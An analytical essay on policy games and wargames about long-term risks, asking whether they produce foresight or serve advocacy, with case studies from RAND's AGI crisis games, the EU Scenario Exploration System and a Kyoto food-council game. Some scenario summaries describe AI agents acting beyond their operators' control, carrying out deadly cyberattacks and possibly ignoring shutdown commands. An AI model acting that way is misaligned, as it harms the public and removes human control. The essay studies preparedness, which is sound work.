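# Policy games about long-term risks: foresight or advocacy

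## What policy games are and how one is played

A policy game is an exercise in which people play the parts of governments, companies or other organisations and make decisions about an imagined public problem, often one years away. Governments, think tanks and AI companies use such games to think about pandemics, advanced AI and climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. People who work with these games disagree about what they are good for. Some designers value them for revealing possibilities that nobody had foreseen. Others say openly that a game should help change policy. Critics answer that players mostly reach conclusions the designers built into the rules.

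Policy games are a type of serious game, a game designed for a purpose beyond play, such as training, research or persuasion. Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues, in *A Game for all Seasons*, trace the term "serious game" to a 1970 book by Clark Abt, who had education in mind. A policy game is about public decisions, and its players or audience make or influence those decisions. Many of the methods come from the military, and writers in the field often use "wargame" for games that don't involve war. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, apply the word to political crises, disaster response and technology problems.

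### Roles, rules and a world

*Unlocking the potential of gaming for anticipatory governance* (Vervoort, Mangnus and colleagues, 2022) describes a game as a combination of roles, rules and a world. Each player's role defines whom they speak for and what that person or body wants. Rules set limits and incentives, and can represent a constitution, a market or the behaviour of a river. The world is the setting, which designers create with text, pictures and narration. A game could prompt an argument about whom to protect with just a delta city in 2050, a player in the role of finance minister, and a rule that every flood wall uses up two years of spare budget.

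In a game, the players' decisions change the course of events, and those events change what the players can decide next. This two-way influence is central to the working definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). A written scenario also has a world and usually some characters, but its author has settled the plot in advance.

Policy games differ from computer models mainly in who supplies the human behaviour. A modeller has to specify in advance how people will act, while a game designer leaves that to the players, on the theory, as the game designer Volko Ruhnke puts it, that humans tend to be good simulators of humans. The UK Ministry of Defence rates computer models as expensive to set up but easy to repeat and vary, and games as cheap to set up but heavy on decision-makers' time and hard to repeat. A ministry that can spare twelve senior officials for one afternoon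 gets one run of events, which is a poor basis for estimating how likely any outcome is. The Hoover Institution, which runs wargames and archives their data, accordingly tells policymakers that games do not predict what will happen in a crisis, though they can help to explain how and why players arrived at an outcome. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, likewise says that gaming produces better understanding and is not a method for solving problems.

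Policy games and computer models have become harder to tell apart. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) draws on Bankes's older distinction between models that consolidate established knowledge into a stand-in for the real system and models that people use to explore. An exploratory model can change how its user understands the problem, much as a game can. Language models have also begun to replace human players. Hogan and Brennen built a system called Snow Globe in which AI players state their plans in free text and an AI referee narrates the result. They ran a one-move border crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each of three pairings of leaders, which would be impractical with human players. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when a dove faced a hawk and 14 times when both were hawks. Hogan and Brennen warn against reading much into the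 raw frequencies, and they concede that a game without human players is strictly speaking a simulation.

### Four common formats

Policy games differ in how long they take, how structured they are and how they handle adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' actions. Written rules, dice, a computer model or a referee's judgement can determine the outcome. A facilitator runs the session and, in smaller games, is often also the referee.

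| Format | Length | Structure | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Twenty minutes to several days | Players take roles and talk through their responses to a scenario and to surprise events | By the facilitator, or none at all |
| Structured role-play game | Usually a few hours | Turns, goals, a limited number of actions, resources that carry over | Written rules for some actions, the facilitator's judgement for the rest |
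| Matrix game | Usually a few hours | Six to eight players, often in pairs, who give reasons why their actions should succeed | Counter-arguments, then odds from the facilitator and a dice roll |
| Full wargame | Several days, sometimes more than a week | A detailed world, many roles, a large staff | A separate team of referees, often with tables or computer models |

People use these labels loosely. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) call their AI game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, although it has turns and numerical resources and fits the second row better. They also say a full wargame takes from months to more than a year to plan, which partly explains why smaller formats are so common outside defence ministries.

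Adjudication deserves the closest look of the three because it determines what happens when a player tries to do something. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) mainly distinguishes between rigid adjudication, where the game system decides the outcome, and free adjudication, where expert referees do. Rigid systems are fast and treat everyone alike, but they cannot handle an action that their designer did not think of. Free adjudication can handle almost any action, but it takes up the referees' time and lets their opinions and biases affect the result. In semi-rigid adjudication, the referees consult a formal system but can depart from it. Open adjudication brings the players into the discussion, and the matrix game, which Chris Engle invented, is a structured version of it. One side argues that its action works, and the other argues that it fails. The referee then turns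 the quality of the arguments into a probability, and a dice roll decides the outcome.

### One turn of an invented game

Suppose four teams play a structured role-play game about a new virus. The teams represent the government of Norland, where the virus has appeared; the government of neighbouring Sudmark; a vaccine company; and an international health agency. Each turn covers three months. The facilitator uses a public board to track weekly infections (10,000 at the start), trust in each government on a scale of ten, and the vaccine's stage of development.

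The turn opens with a briefing, in which the facilitator reads out a news report about a crowded hospital in Norland's main port and hands each team a card. Norland's players learn from their card that true infections are double the official figure and that their team loses the game if the port closes.

Each team then writes one private order and gives it to the facilitator. Norland holds back the genetic sequence of the virus. The company spends two of its four budget points on a vaccine, Sudmark stockpiles masks, and the agency sends inspectors to the port.

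The players then negotiate for fifteen minutes, and anyone may talk to anyone. The agency offers Norland emergency money in return for the sequence. Norland accepts, though it has already given the facilitator an order to do the opposite. Sudmark believes the deal is genuine and promises to leave its border open.

Now the facilitator adjudicates. One written rule moves the vaccine forward a stage if the company has spent two points and holds the sequence. The company does not hold the sequence, so the vaccine stays where it was. Another rule triples infections in any turn without border controls. No rule covers whether Norland's deception comes to light. The facilitator reasons that inspectors on site make a leak more likely and that state control of the laboratories makes it less likely, and settles on even odds. The facilitator then rolls a die, and the story leaks.

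The board now shows 30,000 infections a week, no further progress on the vaccine, and trust in Norland down from six to four. The next briefing starts from this position, and Sudmark's players go into it knowing that Norland lied to them.

The debrief follows the final turn. In this discussion, players step out of their roles and say what they learned. One Norland player might conclude that governments hide outbreaks. A teammate might object that they hid this one because their card penalized them for a closed port and nothing in the game rewarded honesty. The players chose to conceal the sequence, but the designer chose the losing condition and the tripling rule, and the facilitator chose the even odds. If the debrief stops after the first remark, players leave with a lesson about governments but miss what the objection would have taught them about the game.

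Real sessions use many of the same steps. In the Nexus Game, players act as ministers of two countries that share a river, and each begins with a briefing note from a fictional superior. Afterwards they discuss how the game unfolded and connect it to the real situation, according to *future of river is in your hands* from IIASA, an international research institute for systems analysis in Austria.

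### Anticipatory governance and four ways to treat the future

Much of the academic writing on policy games places them within anticipatory governance, a term that had a narrower meaning when it first became popular. David Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, uses it for a widely shared capacity in society to manage new technologies while they can still be managed. A research centre at Arizona State University tested the approach on nanotechnology. It studied plausible futures, brought social scientists into contact with laboratory work, and involved the public in deliberation. Guston compares anticipation to practice or rehearsal and distinguishes it from prediction, which helps explain the later interest in games.

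Sustainability researchers have since widened the term "anticipatory governance" to mean any governing that deliberately considers possible futures when making present decisions. Vervoort and colleagues include climate strategies, national vision documents and long-term community plans, whether or not anybody used a formal method to write them. A drawback is that this definition covers nearly every long-term plan, however differently the planners think about the future.

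*Four approaches to anticipatory climate governance*, a 2020 review by Muiderman, Gupta and colleagues, sorts out those differences. It compares 144 articles by their conception of the future, the actions they recommend now, and the purpose of those actions. It distinguishes four approaches, and the virus game could serve any of them.

Planners who think in terms of probable futures try to estimate which outcomes are likely and reduce the risk of the bad ones. They would want the game to help them judge how probable a concealed outbreak is and which precautions are worth the money. Those who think in terms of plausible futures hold that several futures are possible and that nobody can rank them, so they would play many different outbreaks to be ready for more than one. Those who think in terms of pluralistic futures hold that different groups have different pasts and want different things,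 and they imagine a future to gather people who will help bring it about. They might let nurses and dock workers design a health system and then campaign for it. Muiderman and colleagues see simulation games playing a growing part in this kind of work.

The remaining approach treats futures as performative, meaning that any claim about the future affects present choices, no matter who makes it or how carefully. Someone who takes this view would ask who wrote the briefing, why it concerns a secretive government and not an underfunded hospital, and which ministry's budget would grow if officials took the story seriously.

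Muiderman and colleagues present these as ideal types. Muiderman found in a later thesis, *The anticipatory governance of sustainable futures*, that most foresight practitioners combine probable, plausible and pluralistic thinking. A single workshop may therefore include some people who want a forecast and others who want to build a movement.

### What different games can inform

Muiderman's approaches concern attitudes to the future, while Elizabeth Bartels, a gaming specialist at the think tank RAND, has sorted policy games by the kind of knowledge they can supply. As Hogan and Brennen explain it, her scheme depends on whether the organisers want to understand a problem or address it, and whether research on it is young or mature. This gives four kinds of game, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise.

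A system exploration game draws out how experts understand a problem and how they think it may develop. It suits a young field and can inform a first map of who matters and what to study next. An alternative conditions game is used to test whether players decide differently when the circumstances change. A health ministry could run the virus game with and without a reward for early reporting to learn whether the reward makes concealment rarer. It would need to run enough sessions to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of who happened to be playing, which is difficult in practice.

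In an innovation game, players look for options that break with the status quo. The game can add candidates to a list of policies, but convincing one facilitator that an idea works doesn't show that it would work in practice. An evaluation game judges players' actions against a standard, such as whether officials who follow the national plan issue a warning within 48 hours. It can inform a decision to adopt or revise the plan. All four types of game involve collecting data. Games meant mainly to teach fall outside the scheme. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put Intelligence Rising among these, though they maintain that its open-ended actions also make it useful for exploring futures.

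### From the Cold War to climate and AI

Policy game designers have disagreed about how much to restrict players since the 1950s, when two divisions of RAND built rival versions of a Cold War game. The mathematicians gave players a fixed menu of moves, and the social scientists let them try anything a real government might do. RAND credits a game it ran in 1961 with the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow, a claim repeated in *A focus on gaming for research*, RAND Europe's brochure for its gaming services. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) sets out the objections that nobody can replicate a free-form game and that a rigid game leaves little room for interesting branches its designers left out. By the early 1990s IIASA was using policy exercises in work on international environmental negotiations, and a new RAND format called "The Day After"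 helped revive interest in gaming after the Cold War. Serious games have since covered climate change, drug policy and antimicrobial resistance, and later AI. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as free-form role-play and acquired a formal structure in 2019. RAND has also built games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most or all kinds of intellectual work.

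### Foresight and advocacy

Foresight here means structured work on possible futures that could change its own organisers' expectations. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Bartels described a RAND team that had modelled the decisions by which a conflict in space might escalate. The team wanted to check the model before paying for a program to examine thousands of cases. Testing such a draft with players counts as foresight because it could show the modellers that they were wrong.

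Advocacy is work meant to win support for a policy, or for a view of a risk, that its makers already hold. According to the British innovation foundation Nesta, the Open Data Institute developed the game Datopolis in 2015 and 2016 to change how the public thinks about open data. There is nothing underhand about this, and Vervoort, for one, has helped draw up design principles for games meant to have political effects.

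A game can be both foresight and advocacy, because foresight depends on how the work could affect its organisers' expectations, and advocacy depends on what the organisers want from other people. *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, puts uncovering unknowns on the same list as "socializing" solutions, which means getting people used to them. The same features of a game also serve both purposes. An article in Lawfare counts control over the players' experience among the advantages of games for research, and a campaigner would value that control just as much.

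The European Commission's Scenario Exploration System combines foresight and advocacy in a single game. In 2013 and 2014, the Commission's in-house research service ran a foresight study with more than 40 participants on what a sustainable transition in Europe could look like. The report had very limited prospects of further use, so the team made a game to give it more influence and to reach people who had not taken part in the study. Four or five players pursue long-term goals across three time horizons, while another player, the "public voice", judges and scores their actions. A session takes up to three hours and covers two contrasting scenarios. The advocacy is mild because the team was promoting a set of scenarios and not a particular law, but they did make the game to bring a finished study to more people.

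Users then adapted the game for other purposes. The Commission's health and food safety department commissioned an edition with scenarios from a different study and played it with its stakeholders, as part of a review of where food policy should go after 15 years of heavy regulation. Another project used the original scenarios to get fishermen, harbour masters and recyclers talking about discarded nets. Bontoux and colleagues report that play produced realistic situations nobody expected, which showed participants dynamics they had not suspected. This is the designers' account of their own game, and it concerns what players discovered more than what organisers did. Still, a department that feeds such a session into a strategic review gives itself the chance to change its mind, whatever the original team hoped to achieve. Conversely, an organiser who books a session for open exploration may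 still be leading players through a future that somebody else wrote, because the person running the game delivers a prescribed narrative at each time horizon.

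## The case that games build foresight

People who defend games as foresight start from the limits of what one person can imagine. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on wargames at RAND and later won a Nobel prize, argued that even a very intelligent person cannot list the things that have not occurred to her. Yuna Wong, a RAND game designer, cites the remark in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) to explain what games are good for. An analyst who tries to list every course a crisis could take will list only the ones she can imagine, and although another month may give her a longer list, it will still be limited to her own ideas.

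Schelling defended crisis games inside RAND in 1964, in an exchange of drafts with Robert Levine and William Jones. Levine was less enthusiastic about the games, but he thought the issues were still relevant enough in 1991 to republish the whole exchange, as the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, by Lytwyn, quotes a 1987 paper in which Schelling still recommended games and exercises as a way to "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances".

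A second player helps because he has his own information and aims. An analyst who writes both sides of a crisis knows what each side means, so when she has one side send a warning, the other side understands it as a warning. Separate teams don't know each other's intentions. In the invented virus game, Sudmark promised to leave its border open because its players believed in a deal that Norland had already broken. To write that turn, a single author would have had to think of the deception herself.

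Wong gives an example from her own work, a game about deterrence in a future where China dominates its region and every side has autonomous weapons. Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only other robots, and that nobody would care much. Instead the fighting escalated until people died, and she says it was a different game after the first deaths. This is foresight in the strict sense, because the game contradicted what the organisers expected. Her other finding, that the machines escalated in ways their human users could not manage, is weaker because the game used no real autonomous weapons, so the designers or the players had to decide how the machines behaved.

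Schelling's argument works best as a claim about possibility. A single session can show that sensible people with certain aims might do something the organisers had ruled out, but not that they probably would. A move may surprise everyone because no real government would make it. A hostile reviewer or a colleague from another country can also think of things the first analyst missed, but a game adds an opponent who has a reason to make trouble and can respond to what has just happened.

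### Pressure and missing authority

Perla and McGrady, in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), focus more on what happens to the players. Both were practitioners from CNA, where Perla had worked for more than thirty years. They argue that a game's success depends on something less tangible than facts or models, and that a successful game makes its participants better decision makers. According to a summary of their explanation in World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, a good wargame is a story in which winning or losing matters enough psychologically to give players a stake in the outcome, so they make more realistic decisions.

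Games add time pressure, secrecy and conflicting goals. A health minister at a seminar can say in good faith that she would report an outbreak at once. In a game, with five minutes to decide, a confidential figure twice as high as the public one and a port she must keep open, she may find that she hesitates. The seminar would not have revealed this. Still, the fact that players care is weak evidence that they behave as they would in office. Nobody in a two-hour session faces an election or a court, and a gripping scenario may be inaccurate.

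The remaining argument is much more modest. Players who know their own institutions can discover, before a crisis, that nobody has the authority or the information to act. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a wargame that brings national security officials together with emergency managers and private infrastructure operators. In one scenario, China moves against Taiwan while hackers attack American banks and the power grid. In an ordinary disaster, local and state agencies respond first and the federal government provides backup. The researchers concluded that this order would fail in such a conflict, because it might be unclear at first whether the disruptions were linked, and the federal government would lose ground by waiting. They want Washington to decide in advance what powers it has to act. They also warn that existing systems, which suit short regional disasters, could break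 down as states began to hoard resources.

A finding like that can be sound even if nobody plays China convincingly, because it depends on whether a state emergency manager and a federal official are right about what their own offices can do, which they are well placed to know.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND's largest set of AI games rests mainly on this last argument. The games run on what RAND calls its Infinite Potential platform and adapt the older "Day After" format. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the US government is unlikely to deal with the effects of AGI mainly through policy made in advance, because those effects could be so large and their form is so uncertain. They think it will more likely respond to one crisis after another. The organisers therefore ask what players try to find out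 in a crisis, which capabilities they wish they had, and which playbooks (response plans prepared beforehand) are needed.

A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. In the standard version, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their department's interests but need not imitate whoever holds the job. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

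An expert opens the first turn with a briefing on the crisis and answers questions, and the facilitator leads a discussion of objectives and options. In the second turn, players receive news, usually bad. They then look back at their first recommendations, and in some sessions they also work out what the government could have done earlier to prevent the crisis. A dedicated notetaker records the issues, capabilities and playbooks that come up, including those that players only imply. RAND analysts compare the notes from several sessions and write a report.

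By late 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, or more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations. The first report was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers biological weapons, and the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes a report on a confrontation with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (RAND, 2026) covers domestic unrest, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (RAND, 2026) covers jobs and taxes. RAND has also pooled five scenarios in a report on the collapse of social, economic and technical control,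 and has pooled games held or set in Europe.

| Scenario | Games | What the players face | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; a US company then claims to have AGI and asks for government support | Predd and colleagues |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack by an unknown culprit leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles; the culprits turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls | Smith and colleagues |
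| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Shenk and colleagues |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system closes off American access to Chinese networks; cyberattacks on the US and Taiwan follow | *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then attacks AI infrastructure | RAND |
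| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | Advanced AI disrupts the economy | RAND |
| Five pooled scenarios, including Cyber Surprise | 26 | AGI outpaces governance in several different settings | RAND |
| Games in or about Europe | 17 | AGI outpaces governance, with consequences for Europe | RAND |

Adding these numbers up may well count the same session more than once. Business and Civil Society is in both of the 26-game sets, whose dates overlap, and one of the five pooled scenarios is about European energy.

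The Robot Insurgency games most clearly show what the method can find. In the first turn nobody knows who attacked, and in all four sessions the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A government cannot mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response a week later.

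That result is useful and more specific than a general call for better intelligence. Players then looked for steps that would make sense whoever was guilty, such as hardening military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down robots and control systems on a large scale, or that it knew which ones to shut down first. Some wanted physical off-switches, because a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over a network. In two sessions, players discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

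The argument from institutional gaps relies on players who know the institutions. An official's remark that her agency has no plan for shutting down delivery robots is evidence about the agency, but a junior researcher who said the same thing would be making a reasonable guess. Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them played in the fourth session. Nine of the twelve players in the third session were junior analysts. RAND also chose many of its government guests for their work on AI or their interest in it, and it made small changes to the scenario between sessions.

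In Two Moonshots, players' advice followed from their beliefs about AGI. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared the technology recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act faster than normal government procedure allows. The game mapped a disagreement, which is the purpose of Bartels's system exploration games. Officials who disagree about export controls might do better to debate whether an early lead would last.

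The Viral Uplift games had 119 participants, whose top priorities were biological surveillance and early warning. They were divided over whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. In the economic games, players expected AGI to displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could handle, and they worried that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. They could not resolve the dilemma that slower adoption could make the United States lose its position against China, while faster adoption could worsen unrest at home.

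Some of the reported findings go beyond what a game can establish. RAND writes that players in Societal Warfare found that hostile propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted government and AI firms. The players were former officials, academics and law students, and they could only suspect this because no such audience took part. The observation that state and local officials would face such a campaign first, without clear channels to federal agencies, is better supported.

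*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials with direct responsibility played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, for cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and harming a national champion. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and anybody could download it, so pressure on one company no longer solved the problem. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They also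 had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Conflicting goals shaped these sessions, as the theory predicts, and a government could set the missing threshold with little effort.

### What the format leaves out

Nobody plays the opponent in the format that Smith and colleagues describe. All the players sit on the same committee, and RAND has prepared both turns before they arrive. Schelling's argument about thinking opponents therefore gives these games little support. The players can surprise one another and RAND, but nobody with different interests responds to their decisions in the first turn.

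The omission matters most for Cyber Surprise. American intelligence learns that China has a system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs flaws in software. US agencies start to lose access to networks they had been able to enter for years. Over the following week, attacks hit American factories, banks and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The attacker might be the Chinese state, an AI system out of its operators' control, or somebody else taking advantage of the confusion.

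Many players in the six sessions argued for escalation, proposing to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the access while it lasted. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model, and several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They took these positions although they knew little about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American systems had come.

The same logic would apply outside the game. Access that will be worthless next week is tempting to use today, even at the risk of retaliation, so one side's defensive improvement can provoke an attack from the other. That may be the most valuable idea to come out of the series. It is harder to tell from the escalation how an American cabinet would behave, because the scenario gave players an asset they were about to lose and included no Chinese team to hit back, call with an explanation or offer a deal. In Robot Insurgency,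 where the culprit turned out to be an AI system outside anyone's control, players of the same type saw a need to cooperate with China.

RAND's method of combining notes creates another difficulty. Its analysts look for themes that recur across sessions, and for the economic games they used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes before a review for accuracy. This is a sensible way to find out what most groups considered important. But Schelling valued games for the idea that nobody else had, and a search for common themes tends to discard an idea that comes up only once in 26 sessions.

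RAND has also built games about the rivalry that Cyber Surprise shows from one side. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game about national leaders who must bring AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems. It examines how the technology's development and use would change relations between states. RAND draws lessons about both how nations behave and how to design such games.

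Breakwater, the newer game, has a narrower subject. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) uses it to examine three questions: when a competitor in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the willingness to take risks, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the competition over time. Cyber Surprise left the first question unanswered, and the second follows up on the pattern in Two Moonshots. RAND rightly presents what it learned from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. A hypothesis about preventive attack can be useful after three or four games, provided that somebody then looks for evidence elsewhere.

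### Findings that follow from the premise

Every Infinite Potential scenario assumes that advances in AGI outpace governance. The reports then recommend that governments build more capacity: independent evaluation of AI models, faster attribution of attacks, labour market monitoring, and emergency spending powers agreed in advance. A sceptic can reply that this recommendation is built into the premise, because players who are told that governance has fallen behind are unlikely to conclude that it has kept up.

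The objection also applies beyond the scenarios. Organisers ask players which capabilities and playbooks they lack, and notetakers listen for capabilities that the conversation implies. A group that thought existing arrangements were adequate would give notetakers little to record. Players also do not have to find the money for new capabilities, so each one looks free.

RAND's best answer is that the findings are conditional. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical and say that people do not agree on what the term means. On this reading, a report describes what officials would miss if a crisis of this type came. A fire drill likewise assumes a fire, and people accept that it does not show how often buildings burn.

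This answer holds for the detailed findings. The premise guarantees that players will find something missing, but it does not determine what. The assumption that AGI outpaces governance does not imply that the right responses to three suspects would be mutually exclusive, or that players would rank disease surveillance above everything else in a pandemic. Those results came from the discussion and, in part, from the particular scenario.

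It works less well for the recommendations, because these tend to leave out the condition that the crisis happens. In its economic report, RAND tells policymakers to develop emergency fiscal tools and to try out shorter working weeks and a universal basic income. A game can't provide all the information a government needs to decide whether to pay for such things. Suppose a capability costs *c*, the crisis has probability *p*, and the capability would prevent damage worth *b* if the crisis came. Leaving aside its other uses, the capability is worth building roughly when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. Players can give a rough idea of *b*, but they learn nothing about *p*, which the scenario sets at one, and they rarely discuss *c*. Some proposals are worth adopting anyway because they are cheap or useful in other emergencies. Secure backup communications, for example, would also help against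 ordinary hackers. A national basic income programme needs a stronger justification than players' support for it in an imagined collapse.

Organisers can also vary the premise, as in the European Commission's Scenario Exploration System. *The JRC Scenario Exploration System* (Bontoux, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2016) describes how the experts in the original study picked the two influences on Europe's economy that seemed most uncertain and most important. One was whether society would be collaborative or individualistic, and the other was whether taxes and public spending would support sustainability. Combining the extremes gave four futures for 2035. In one, climate disasters have produced strong solidarity and large public projects. In another, national government is weak, inequality has grown, and people rely on themselves and their city.

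The game master normally picks the session's two futures from opposite corners. Players go through all three rounds, set five, ten and twenty years ahead, in the first future and then again in the second. They keep the same role and goal, but the world around them changes, including how many resource tokens each role receives. The public voice scores an action by awarding it impact tokens, which multiply the resource tokens behind it, so three resource tokens and two impact tokens make six points. A strategy that made a business prosper in one future may achieve little in the other, and the game master then asks the players to explain the difference.

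A player who sees her plan work in one world and fail in the next learns how much depended on the assumptions, which no single crisis scenario can teach. Facilitators of an Infinite Potential session could apply this idea by giving the same committee a second crisis, in which the alarming claim about AGI proves false, and comparing what the players wanted in each case.

Even so, the Commission's game varies only some of its premises. All four futures describe paths towards a more sustainable Europe, and the rules place every player's long-term goal within sustainable development. The scoring also favours cooperation, because everyone who joins an action receives its full score. If one player puts three tokens into a joint action, another puts in two, and the public voice awards it two impact tokens, each player gets ten points. If they acted separately with the same public approval, they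 would get six and four. A player's conclusion that alliances work may therefore come partly from the scoring rule.

By the time they published, Bontoux and colleagues had tested two versions of the rules side by side and run more than 20 games with over 100 participants. They noticed that when time was short after the game, players often did not fully understand what had happened. Players need a proper debrief to compare the futures, and busy officials are most likely to skip that part. Players are also asked to record the reasons for each move, so organisers have something to study even if the players have to leave right after the game.

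### Who pays for the games

RAND says it funded the Robot Insurgency report with income from its operations and gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. The report on the five pooled scenarios has nearly the same list, without Tallinn and with Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Several of these donors have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that its researchers initiated the work independently and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

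There is some evidence that donors did not change RAND's conclusions. RAND paid for the Societal Warfare and economic reports from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and money from its investment fund. Those reports make much the same recommendations as the ones that list outside donors: more insight into AI companies, faster attribution and playbooks. But the same centre designed all the games in the same format, so the comparison cannot rule out a subtler influence. Donors can also affect the field without changing any findings. By supporting a centre that studies AGI, they help to decide that officials spend an afternoon on rogue AI agents rather than on, say, errors in welfare software.

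Google DeepMind's position is different, because the company makes the technology that its game is about. It designed Science 2030, a role-playing game about AI in scientific research, with Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity behind Intelligence Rising. In the paper *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues present the game as a contribution to foresight. They argue that policy papers and round tables are often too slow or too vague for AI, and that even good forecasts do not make people grapple with the messiness of human decisions. They say they chose science partly because it involves policymakers, funders, universities and company laboratories, whose incentives and timetables clash, and partly because DeepMind believes science could be the most consequential use of AI.

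The company is open about its role. It presented the game to the public in June 2026 with the charity and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) advertised the session as a way to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science and identify both risks and opportunities. The image of a wind tunnel suits testing a design that one means to build better than it suits deciding whether to build it. A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to prefer the testing.

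Unlike a think tank, which can only tell others about a dangerous incentive it discovers, DeepMind can respond by changing a release date or a research plan. Its involvement in a game would be a strength if players from universities or funding bodies could raise a problem that DeepMind had not considered, and if the company then changed its plans.

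## The case for games that set out to change policy

Organisers of foresight games usually hope that somebody will act on what the players discover, but they can leave that until after the debrief. In *Not just playing*, Vervoort, Milkoreit and colleagues (2022) argue that simulation games would do far more for climate governance if designers built them from the start to affect planning and action in the present. They also say that a designer who does this is engaging in politics and is responsible for understanding and managing the resulting influence.

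Vervoort and Gupta (2018), in *Anticipating Climate Futures in a 1.5 °C Era*, hold that foresight itself affects present-day politics, as do people who treat futures as performative. This gives researchers who want to avoid political influence a reason to doubt that they can. On this view, a designer who disclaims any political aim will still have political effects, but will not have thought about them.

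*Not just playing* applies the argument to two games its authors helped make, one for people who work with food in Kyoto and one for the UN climate talks.

### A council that Kyoto did not have

A food policy council brings together people from different parts of a local food system to examine existing policies and propose new ones. Toronto, Minneapolis and many other North American cities have one, but they are uncommon in Japan. FEAST, a research project based in Kyoto, held two seminars on the American and Canadian councils and recruited its first participants from the attendees. In *New pathways for governing food system transformations*, Mangnus, Vervoort and colleagues (2019) describe the process that followed. The researchers interviewed participants about the food system they wanted to see in 2050. Groups then chose a vision and worked backwards from it, step by step, to what they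 could do tomorrow, and the games came after that as the last stage.

In the Food Policy Council Simulator, three to five players sit at a table with a facilitator. Each player fills in a role card based on their real occupation and picks three issues for the council's agenda. Play proceeds a year at a time. The players draw three cards from a set of thirty "seeds", which are small existing initiatives. One card comes from Kyoto, one from the rest of Japan and one from elsewhere in the world. The players write a plan and a budget inspired by these cards. The facilitator rates the plan's feasibility as a percentage, and the players roll a twenty-sided die to see whether it succeeds. If it fails, they discuss plausible reasons, spend some of their money on improvements and roll again. A last roll determines whether a natural disaster strikes that year. The table with the most successful plans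 wins.

The players practise the ordinary work of a council, such as agreeing on an agenda, dividing up money and explaining why something went wrong, but they don't practise getting the council accepted. In the game, Kyoto already has a council with money to spend, and no player has the job of opposing it. A die decides whether a plan fails, and the players make up the reason afterwards. This is reasonable for a rehearsal, but it makes the institution look easier to set up than it would be.

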